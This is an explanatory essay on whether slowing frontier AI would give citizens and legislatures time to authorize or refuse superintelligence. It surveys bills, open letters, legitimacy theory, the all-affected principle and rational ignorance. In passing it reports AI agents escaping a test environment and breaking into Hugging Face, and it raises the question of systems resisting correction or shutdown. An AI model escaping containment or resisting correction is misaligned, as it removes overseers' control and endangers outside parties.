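# Public Understanding, Democratic Deliberation and Legitimacy as Reasons to Slow AI Development

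## The claim that slowing AI would let the public decide

Since 2023, scientists, politicians and some heads of technology companies have asked the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to slow down or stop. Most give safety as the reason, saying that engineers do not yet know how to control such systems and that safety research needs time to catch up. Some also appeal to democracy. They argue that a few companies are making choices that may alter how nearly everyone lives, and that a slower pace would give citizens and their representatives time to understand what those companies are building and then permit or refuse it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation.

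A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, from a slower release schedule to a full pause. A *moratorium* is a slowdown in which a law or agreement formally halts development, usually until a set date or until a condition is met. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

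Campaigners define superintelligence in more than one way. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to a press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The release announced a statement whose preamble instead refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks", according to the copy reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A machine that beat every human at 60 per cent of cognitive tasks would meet only the first definition, so anyone who asks the public to authorize or refuse superintelligence has to settle which definition they mean.

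### The steps of the argument

People who make the democratic argument seldom spell it out. In full it has six steps.

1. A slowdown gives time. Developers build more slowly, by choice or under a law, and the most consequential systems arrive later than they otherwise would.
2. In that time people learn. Citizens and legislators come to know roughly what the systems can do and what experts disagree about.
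3. Opinion settles. People reach views that they would give again a month later, and that survive hearing the other side.
4. Citizens and legislatures deliberate. They weigh reasons with one another and work out what they could accept.
5. An accountable body decides. A parliament, a government answerable to one, or the voters themselves permit the technology, limit it or refuse it.
6. The decision is legitimate. People who wanted a different outcome still have good reason to accept this one.

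A sample of the public can carry out the fourth step, without a debate among millions. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot to mirror a population meet over several sessions, hear evidence and write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey such a group before and after balanced briefing and discussion, and usually compare it with a control group.

Any of the six steps can fail even if the others hold. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the world may gain very little time. People may have two extra years and spend them thinking about other issues, such as rents and wars. They may learn a good deal and still change their minds with every new incident. Even if a majority settles on a view, no legislature may put the matter on its agenda, and a legislature that does act may pass a law that voters believe the companies wrote. If, for illustration,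 each step had a four-in-five chance once the previous one had succeeded, all six would succeed about one time in four.

That sum is too strict in one respect, because some steps have substitutes. Parliaments regularly pass technical laws on the advice of committees while most voters know nothing about the subject. An AI law passed this way might still be good, but the extra time would have helped legislators and their advisers, and the claim that it let *the public* decide would need a different defence.

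Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time, and that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks the time could be used to study current models closely. Someone who wants to slow AI for democratic reasons should be just as specific about what citizens and legislators would do in, say, the third or eighteenth month that they are not doing already.

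### How little time there is

In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, reported tests by the AI Security Institute, the government body that examines frontier models. The length of computer-security task that the models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the most recent models were well above that trend. If that trend merely held, the length would grow about fivefold while a legislature spent a year passing a law, and nearly thirtyfold if it took two years. The measure comes from a government tester with no product to sell, but it covers only one field, and task length is a rough guide to what a system can do in the world.

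AI companies also report rapid progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the evaluation group METR found that one of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview, could work on a task for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could then measure. Amodei adds that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Company heads have an interest in describing their products as powerful, so their claims are weaker evidence than the institute's measurements.

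Some of them also want time for society to adapt to AI and put defences in place, which resembles letting the public decide but is not the same. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that developers may have to pace AI so that society can "harden" around new capability levels, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A society could harden thoroughly in this sense without being asked whether it wanted the capabilities.

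### Proposals that rest on safety

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calls for a slowdown multiplied afterward.

The most drastic proposals would prohibit superintelligence outright. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons to ban its development, deployment and operation (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The campaign group ControlAI drafted the text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, whose first purpose is to prevent such systems effectively within the United Kingdom. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes its definition, which covers systems that could seriously damage national security through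 a capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. The definition does not depend on how many cognitive tasks a system can perform. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the inputs that could be used to build such a system.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law, and the Commons scheduled its second reading for 13 November. Such bills rarely become law, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue and put pressure on ministers. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said this one was unlikely to go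 much further without government backing.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, introduced it the same month. The act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had put safety rules in place. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders' office, the agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, with advice from a board of experts. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*), and companies could be forced to close. The public would take part by electing the Congress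 that would pass the act, but the pause would end once the rules were in place, whether or not voters then wanted development to resume.

Congress has not passed it. An opinion article on Common Dreams in September noted that the Republican speaker had sent the House home to campaign for the midterm elections, which made any AI legislation unlikely before a new Congress sat in January 2027. In late November Sanders urged what he called the new Democratic majority to pass the pause and the ban, along with a national moratorium on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Other members have proposed milder bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan want transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting from the largest developers. Another bill, from three senators of both parties, would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe,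 which could slow frontier development one model at a time.

The main text from inside the AI companies is an open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for help in building the tools to slow AI if that ever became necessary. The copy published in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* has 1,224 signatories, who ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They want no change of pace now. They say society may need to "buy time" to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but they don't list a public decision among the reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably be fatal, complained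 that talk of security measures and oversight makes the danger look manageable by ordinary means.

Amodei went further in September. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, common limits on the pace of progress for companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, chiefly for work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their makers intend. He treats public deliberation as a further benefit. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) set out principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei also wants any federal law to let the states go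 further in most areas, so fifty state legislatures could still decide on stricter rules.

So far the plan has advanced only where companies could act alone. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* judges that the access falls short of what an employee gets, because the companies are guarding their trade secrets. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the idea an attempt to curb China's AI development. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which deals with internal controls and outside auditors and requires nothing of legislatures or voters. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce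 it, according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026). Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his own first step.

Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the approach to superintelligence does not address the threat of extinction, and that only a worldwide ban would. If he is right about the threat, extra time for deliberation is valuable only if it ends in a decision not to build superintelligence. He also thinks governments can move fast once they understand the risk, and points out that the 70 British parliamentarians signed their letter within three days of a widely publicized resignation at Anthropic. But signing a letter is easier than passing a law, and the bill they supported still lacks the government's backing.

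### Proposals that give the public a part

A few participants put public authority at the centre. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, wrote alongside it that democratic processes rather than individual companies should decide the pace of progress, and that they cannot do so while the public and policymakers lack the necessary information. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately, so that society can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". His social media post is the plainest current version of the whole six-step argument.

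British politicians have argued that elected governments should decide how AI develops. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called for an AI safety bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee wants a regulator that can pause high-risk training, and it holds that ministers must decide what risks society should accept because they answer to Parliament, according to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. On 30 November, Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). His four proposed guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public confidence, and none is a prohibition. He hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester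 Compact" at a summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it would grow about fivefold before that summit.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, is the only one of the prominent texts that makes public agreement a formal condition. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Neither scientific consensus nor public support alone would be enough to lift the prohibition. The statement has no legal force and covers only superintelligence, and the institute presents it as compatible with continued work on AI tools for medicine,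 energy and education.

The signatories emphasise different conditions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the proposal as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures, which leaves out the condition of public agreement. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it agreed. The statement does not specify whose agreement would count or how to establish it. On a loose reading, a run of favourable polls in one country might be enough, while a strict reading would require at least a referendum or an act of parliament, perhaps in many countries at once.

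## Why public authorization is said to matter

Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence need to know why public agreement matters before they can say whose agreement should count as "public buy-in". Political theorists disagree about what makes a decision legitimate, and their answers lead to very different ways of deciding whether to build superintelligence.

### Grounds of legitimacy

One argument for public authorization is based on consent. A patient's agreement can make an operation permissible that would be assault if the patient had refused. Hardly anyone has agreed to live under their government in this way, so philosophers have looked for a weaker condition. According to *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026), John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens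 can endorse. His test concerns what people could accept, so a philosopher can apply it without asking anyone.

In research on the European Union, Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which depends on how far people take part in making the laws, from output legitimacy, which depends on how well the laws solve problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy for the process in between. It depends on whether officials have to answer for their decisions, citizens can find out what is going on, organised groups get a hearing, and the process works efficiently. She matches input to Abraham Lincoln's government of and by the people and output to his government for the people, and says throughput adds government *with* the people.

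To build superintelligence on the basis of consent, a government would need everyone the system might harm to agree. Input legitimacy would require a vote by citizens or by representatives they could later remove. Throughput legitimacy would require the government to publish test results, hear opponents, give its reasons and take responsibility if those reasons turned out to be bad. Companies treat much of the evidence as a trade secret, so a legislature could hold a fair vote and still fall short of throughput legitimacy.

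Output legitimacy is harder to appeal to, because the results come after the decision. The European Central Bank has little input legitimacy, since voters do not choose its governors, but people can look at its record and governments can in principle change its mandate. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, which they can check from its past performance. The first superintelligence would have no record to check. Rost adds that even once it had a record, people might be unable to judge the performance of a system far more capable than they are.

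Scharpf concluded that the European Union had to rely on good results for its legitimacy because it lacked a single people with a common identity. The world has even less of a common identity, so a global decision on superintelligence would face the same problem. But it could not rely on good results, because nobody can demonstrate them beforehand.

### The argument in five premises

Campaigners and scholars have made most of the case for public authorization in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows.

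1. Building superintelligence would affect everyone.
2. The decision to build it may be irreversible.
3. No accountable body has made that decision.
4. A decision that affects everyone and may be irreversible needs authorization by an accountable body.
5. Authorization takes more time than developers will leave at their present pace.

On this argument, developers should slow down until an accountable body has decided whether superintelligence should be built. Even someone who thinks it is a good idea and hopes the body will approve it could accept this conclusion.

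### Effects on everyone, possibly for good

Few people on either side dispute that superintelligence would affect everyone. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of extinction.

Even a safe AI system could lead citizens to lose self-government, according to *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023). Lazar is a philosopher, and Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive task. Such a system would probably be better than most people at writing, applying and enforcing rules, so clubs, schools and government agencies would have good reason to hand that work over to it. Later they might also let it choose their priorities. Citizens would lose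 self-government gradually, through a series of convenient choices.

This reasoning does not apply to the chatbots that companies sell now. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley sees no injustice in the Taliban having no influence over the values of a private product. He would reconsider only if AI came to determine nearly everything that happens on Earth.

Public authorization would also be difficult in practice. If developers reach superintelligence, they will do so through a series of training runs, and no single run has to look especially important. A legislature can authorize only what it can identify, so it would have to choose a threshold in advance, and campaigners already define superintelligence in incompatible ways.

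On irreversibility, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path, including by slowing the "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of AI progress. The main worry is that people could not switch the system off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down. Rost describes it as an open question whether anyone can make a system corrigible once it is capable enough to resist. This uncertainty is enough to support the premise, which requires only that the decision *may* be irreversible.

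Refusing to build superintelligence looks easier to undo than building it. In "The choice before us", the last chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that people could still go further later, with strong safety guarantees and after "a meaningful global dialogue". But the restrictions he proposes include hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, which governments would enforce partly through the few companies that make specialised chips. Officials may not want to give up these powers. Forethought recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, which would reduce that danger. Delay would also hurt people whom AI might have helped in the meantime.

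### Whether anyone accountable has already decided

Lazar and Pascal say that a few people at very few companies are making the choice. They argue that a company's board cannot represent the societies that AGI would transform, and that once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, their financial interests will determine the company's priorities, whatever its legal structure.

Some companies have consulted the public. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for judging how much power such efforts give the public. At level 0 the company or government decides alone, and at level 1 a public process informs its decision. At level 2 the process produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the company or government uses a set procedure to amend or veto it. Level 3 removes the veto. At level 4 binding processes start automatically when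 some condition is met, such as the planned release of a new model, and at level 5 the public also controls when and how to use these processes. Anthropic once asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model. It used the resulting principles to train a research model, and one of them to train a model it released. This was arguably level 1, and Anthropic asked the group only how a model should behave, not whether the company should build more powerful ones.

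A defender of the companies could reply that elected governments have known about the companies' aims for years and have let them continue. Most legal systems allow people to do what the law does not forbid. President Trump also recently rejected a slowdown, and the British government turned down the bill to ban superintelligence. Both answer to voters, and on this view regulation by elected governments already amounts to authorization.

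Lazar and Pascal's distinction between guardrails and a "greenlight" can answer much of this. Rules about how to build a system safely assume that someone will build it. When Britain's ministers called one bill the wrong approach, they did not thereby approve everything it would have banned. The House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026, according to Rost, but holding a debate does not authorize development.

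Trump's refusal is harder to dismiss because it came from the elected president of the country where most of the leading companies are based. His answer has some input legitimacy, though he gave it without a vote in Congress and while companies held much of the evidence. The premise is easier to defend if narrowed to the claim that no legislature has considered whether to allow superintelligence and then voted to allow it.

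### Technologies that nobody voted on

No electorate approved the printing press, the car or the internet, and few people think that this makes them illegitimate. If ordinary technologies don't need a vote, someone who wants one for superintelligence has to explain why it is different.

Masley thinks a general requirement to hold public votes would be dangerous as well as unusual. He imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town votes on everything built there, the mosque will probably lose. Masley calls this "homogenizing" democracy, because it lets a majority impose its view of the good life. He prefers "pluralist" democracy, in which people control how the state governs them but cannot use that control to make everyone live alike.

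Masley applies the same reasoning to AI. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. He thinks it would plainly be wrong to ban a product that a quarter of the population liked, half hated and the rest didn't care about. He mainly criticizes campaigners who say nobody wants data centers, when millions of people use the services that run in them.

The mosque example is a good argument against voting on chatbots, but it doesn't extend well to superintelligence. The town's Catholics can worship as before once the mosque opens, whereas people who want nothing to do with superintelligence could not opt out of its effects. Masley accepts this. He thinks citizens should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons, and he objects to AI risks, including existential ones, that people "never signed up for".

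The disagreement is about evidence of harm. Masley warns that people who dislike something tend to exaggerate the damage it does to others, and he thinks most of the frightening stories about data centers do not hold up when examined. A town that wanted to block a mosque could similarly complain about traffic. The evidence of harm from superintelligence consists of technical arguments, researchers' warnings and the companies' own statements. That is better evidence than a majority's dislike, but much weaker than the evidence that nuclear weapons kill people.

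Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning to show that societies can choose to slow or stop a technology. But cloning had no industry comparable to AI's, which attracts hundreds of billions of dollars in investment a year, and there was no global vote on it. The case is better evidence that governments can restrain a technology than that the public has to authorize one.

### The consent argument

According to a stricter argument, nobody may expose another person to a serious risk of death without that person's consent, even if a majority approves. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to such a risk, and most people have not consented, so on this view nobody may build it.

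The Truthdig opinion article *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls it tyranny to build superintelligence without permission. It describes a hypothetical fertilizer company in Toronto that announces its new compound might, by its own estimate, kill everyone in North America. The authorities would stop the company at once, without needing a referendum. Rost reports that prominent researchers also regard superintelligence without explicit consent from all of humanity as an impermissible imposition.

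Using AI, for example to find a recipe, does not imply agreement to superintelligence, although one objection to requiring public authorization is that hundreds of millions of people have consented by using AI. Many use it because their employer expects it or because they are afraid of falling behind, and people who have never used it have not consented even in this sense.

A better objection is that people constantly impose risks on one another without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and power stations pollute the air of people who live downwind. Banning every risk imposed without consent would make ordinary life impossible, so the consent argument can apply only to risks above some level. Whether superintelligence is above that level depends on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and experts' estimates vary enormously, so the consent argument does not avoid the dispute about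 risk.

The fertilizer example also fits badly with the argument for a vote. If the danger were that great, a 60 per cent vote in favour would hardly entitle the company to endanger the other 40 per cent. If the danger were tiny, the company might not need a vote. A majority's approval matters most between these extremes, where the risk is too large for a company to impose on its own authority but small enough that people who lost the vote could reasonably accept it.

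Lazar and Pascal fear that people will gradually hand government over to machines, which could happen even if the risk of catastrophe were low. They think democratic institutions may need redesigning to keep control of AGI, and that only the people can legitimately redesign them. Many democracies already require a special vote to change their constitutions. The loss of self-government is therefore a better reason for public authorization than the risk of extinction, because a high risk of extinction is a reason not to build the system even if the public approves.

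### Time, and slowdowns without a mandate

Authorization takes longer when more depends on it. A pollster can report within days, while a legislature taking evidence and amending a bill may need a year or more. Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving binding power to a public process whose participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, because that could lock in a badly made decision. Their warning supports the premise that authorization takes time.

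But a legislature could also act first and deliberate afterwards, by passing a short ban on training models above some threshold and using that time to decide on something permanent. The rule that applies while people are undecided therefore matters a great deal. At present developers may continue until someone stops them, so public indecision favours them. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, they would have to wait until scientists and the public agreed, so indecision would delay them.

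Opponents of a slowdown can object that the public voted for neither the race nor the slowdown. When the heads of a few companies agree on a common pace, as Amodei hopes they will, they decide on behalf of patients who are waiting for new medicines as well as people who are afraid of AI. Such an agreement is still level 0 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work Rost applies to superintelligence, defines freedom as the absence of anyone with the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in your life, even if they never use it. By that definition, the public is no freer when companies slow down out of goodwill, because the companies could speed up again whenever they liked.

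One reply to the objection that a slowdown would also lack public authorization is that a company doesn't need permission to leave something unbuilt. This is a good reply for a single company that decides to wait. It is weaker for an agreement among rivals, and it fails for a government order that binds companies against their will. But if a legislature imposes the slowdown, the objection itself is much weaker, because the slowdown then has the public mandate that the race to build AI lacks.

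Another reply is that a slowdown can be reversed. If it lets people vote, they can vote to end it, whereas a vote held after someone has built superintelligence may come too late to change anything. This can justify a slowdown that nobody has authorized, but only if it is short and leads to a decision by a stated date, because an open-ended one would slow development while leaving the same few people in charge.

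### Who counts as the public

The Code of Justinian, the sixth-century collection of Roman law, contains the maxim that what touches all alike must be approved by all. Modern theorists call this idea the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) introduces it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a better climate and others get worse storms. Fung and Gray ask whether people in the countries that lost out should have a say even if the American public fully supported him.

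If Congress voted to permit superintelligence after years of hearings, Americans would have authorized it, but Nigerians and Indonesians would bear the same risks without a vote.

How widely the principle applies depends on its wording. Any full version has to specify whether a decision must actually, probably or possibly affect a person's interests (Angell and Huseby 2020). The "actually" version can't determine beforehand who may vote, because the effects depend on the outcome. The political philosopher Robert Goodin accepts "possibly" and concludes that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Many readers take this as proof that the principle is absurd, and it does seem excessive for most decisions, such as a town's parking rules. For superintelligence the result is fairly natural, because the effects could reach everyone.

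The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it was probably the best general rule of inclusion available, but he noted its awkward consequences. People who pay more tax might claim more votes because tax decisions affect them more. A friend in Latin America had told him, half-seriously, that people there should vote in American elections. The problem of unequal shares also arises with AI. If influence should match how much a person stands to lose, translators might deserve more of it than plumbers, and the young more than the old.

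The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to everyone who must obey a law. It fits existing elections well, since Americans obey American laws and vote for the people who make them. By this principle, only Americans would need to approve what American companies build. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in even its best version and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle. Superintelligence creates another difficulty. If the system came to make or enforce rules for everyone, as Lazar and Pascal fear, people everywhere would be its subjects, and both principles would give them a vote.

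Critics usually dismiss a worldwide vote as hopelessly unrealistic. Goodin (*Global democracy*, 2010) replies that Britain's Reform Acts, which gradually extended the vote, came very late in the country's move towards democracy. The comparison makes a global electorate seem more realistic over a century or two, but proponents of authorization want a decision before someone builds superintelligence, which may happen within years.

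People who are not yet born cannot vote. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, so failing to consult them does not violate the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If he is right, the public to be consulted consists of the living and perhaps their close descendants. Someone who disagrees can represent later generations only indirectly, for instance by avoiding decisions those generations could not reverse.

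Fung and Gray mention forms of influence weaker than voting, such as the right to speak in a public body and legal duties on decision-makers to consider the effects on outsiders. They also describe a more modest use of the principle, as a tripwire that alerts people that something may be wrong when a decision harms those who have no influence over it. Used this way, the principle lets anyone object that Indonesians have had no say on superintelligence, without first designing a world parliament. The objection points to a problem but does not settle who should vote.

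### What "public buy-in" could mean

Writers on superintelligence use phrases such as "buy-in", "consent" and "the people" for three different things: a majority in opinion polls, a law, and the agreement of each person.

Campaigners often cite polls. Aguirre says that overwhelming majorities want slower and more careful AI development, and a Truthdig article predicts that the public would probably end the whole project if it had a vote. The article cites, among other evidence, a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults said that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, while 10 per cent said it made them more excited than concerned. People can be concerned about a technology without wanting to shut it down, and Masley points to figures in which more people say AI helps than hurts with most of the things they use it for.

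A poll majority is the easiest form of public buy-in to obtain, which makes it a weak one. If a poll found that 55 per cent of Americans favoured superintelligence, few of the people who now cite polls against it would agree that the public had authorized it. They would ask how the question was worded and whether respondents knew what they were approving. The same questions apply to polls that show opposition.

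Lazar and Pascal's demand is closest to a call for legislation. They want democratic publics to decide "explicitly and affirmatively" whether to have AGI, and they accept that people may govern through representatives. One country could meet this standard with an ordinary act of parliament. The act might forbid training above a set threshold unless the legislature later voted to allow it, which would resemble the automatic triggers at level 4 of Ovadya and colleagues' scale. The act would not bind companies elsewhere or give foreigners a vote.

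Taken literally, the consent argument requires asking every person for consent, which is its most demanding reading. Nobody could meet this requirement, because there are more than eight billion people, many of them young children, and a single refusal would stop the project. In practice it amounts to a permanent ban, and someone who wants that would do better to defend the ban directly than to present it as a question for the public.

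Aguirre draws on more than one of these ideas. He cites poll majorities as evidence of what people want and expects them to act "via our governments", but he says the eventual decision to go beyond tools belongs to "humanity as a whole". *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) makes the related claim that if humanity should choose its own future, it must choose the goals of any single all-powerful AI. In both cases, "humanity" cannot mean every individual, or no decision would ever be made, and no world legislature exists to decide for everyone.

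The nearest practical substitute is a treaty that national legislatures ratify. It would cover far more people than an act of Congress, and governments already know how to negotiate one. But it would give unelected governments the same formal standing as elected ones. People in China, for example, would have a say only in the sense that their government speaks for them in any treaty.

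## Why most voters learn little about technical risks, and whether experts should decide

Whoever authorizes superintelligence, whether voters in a referendum or an elected legislature, should know roughly what they are permitting. The second step of the democratic argument for a slowdown is that citizens would use the extra time to learn this. Economists have long had reason to doubt that they would, and some philosophers conclude that people who know little about politics should not be allowed to vote.

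### The cost of an informed vote

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, assumed that each citizen votes for the party he expects to benefit him most. Studying the parties' policies helps him identify that party, but his choice affects which government he gets only if his vote decides the election. Downs described a single vote as "lost in a sea of other votes" and concluded that everyone has a motive to leave the studying to others (quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, 2017). Political scientists use the term *rational ignorance* for staying uninformed because one vote is too unlikely to matter to justify the effort of learning.

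On this account, a self-interested citizen should study an issue only if

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of casting the deciding vote, *B* is what the citizen gains if the better side wins, and *C* is the cost of learning enough to tell which side that is.

In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state polls from the week before the 2008 American presidential election to estimate the chance that a single vote would decide it. For the average voter, the chance was about 1 in 60 million. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a single vote was most likely to matter, it was about 1 in 10 million.

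Suppose a voter needs 20 hours to get a fair grasp of the dispute about superintelligence and values each hour at $20, so that learning costs her $400. For that to be worthwhile, the election of the better candidate would have to be worth more than $24 billion to the average voter personally, or more than $4 billion to a voter in Colorado. The true threshold is higher, because studying matters only if it changes her vote. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it would move her from the worse candidate to the better one, the average voter's threshold rises to $240 billion.

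Most voters are not this selfish. In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) explain voting as an attempt to improve other people's lives. A 2016 post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage gives the example of a candidate whose victory would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, or $30 billion. At odds of 1 in 60 million, a vote for that candidate is worth $500 to the country, which justifies an hour in a queue. Twenty hours of study with a one-in-ten chance of changing the vote is worth only $50, less than the $400 value of the voter's time. The study becomes worthwhile once the better candidate is worth more than $800 to each American.

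The size of the country hardly affects this result. *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) presents a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters, as long as the election is a single count and not a foregone conclusion. In a larger electorate, each vote is less likely to decide the outcome, but the outcome affects proportionately more people.

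Anyone who thinks superintelligence might kill everybody will put the stakes far above $800 per person. A public-spirited voter who believes this has good reason to study AI, provided that the candidates differ on it. Brennan (2011) claims in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that becoming informed is not worth the time and effort even for altruistic voters, which is too sweeping when the stakes are this high. But voters need to suspect that the stakes are high before they study AI, and most people who have not studied it have no particular reason to suspect this.

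### What extra time changes

Slowing AI development does not change a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote, and it does not make 20 hours of reading any less of a sacrifice. Someone unwilling to spend those hours now would have no better reason to do so if development ran at half the pace.

Extra time could still help indirectly. Journalists might explain the subject better, which would make it easier to learn. People also pick up some knowledge without effort, by using AI at work or hearing about an accident on the news. And a slowdown that lasted through an election might give candidates time to take opposing positions on AI, so that informed voters would have a choice on the issue.

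High stakes and fierce competition don't guarantee that voters will learn. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, reports that ignorance was widespread among voters in the 2000 American presidential election, and apparently in the next campaign too, although both contests were unusually close and controversial. Somin also doubts that voters can make up for ignorance with shortcuts, such as following a party they trust, and thinks shortcuts sometimes make matters worse. Party labels are an especially poor guide on AI, since Republicans and Democrats in Congress have jointly sponsored bills on frontier systems.

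A referendum would not remove the problem. Californians vote directly on many complicated laws, but Zócalo Public Square's *This Poll Makes You Deliberate* points out that they have little reason to study these laws, since each has one vote among millions. James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, says in the same article that the poll overcomes this rational ignorance by giving each participant one voice in a group of ten.

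Legislators have much better reasons than voters to learn about technical risks. A member of the US House of Representatives casts one vote in 435 and has a staff to do much of the reading. The incentive argument is therefore a strong objection to slowing AI development to educate the whole electorate, but a weak one to slowing it so that a legislature can hold hearings. It still has some force against hearings, because voters who pay no attention to AI will not reward a representative for mastering it.

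### Whether many uninformed voters can be right together

Ignorance among individual voters might do little harm if their mistakes cancelled out. If 100 of 1,000 voters know the right answer and the other 900 toss a coin, about 450 of the coin-tossers will also choose the right answer, so it wins by roughly 550 votes to 450. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation, because the result is almost always what a fully informed electorate would have chosen.

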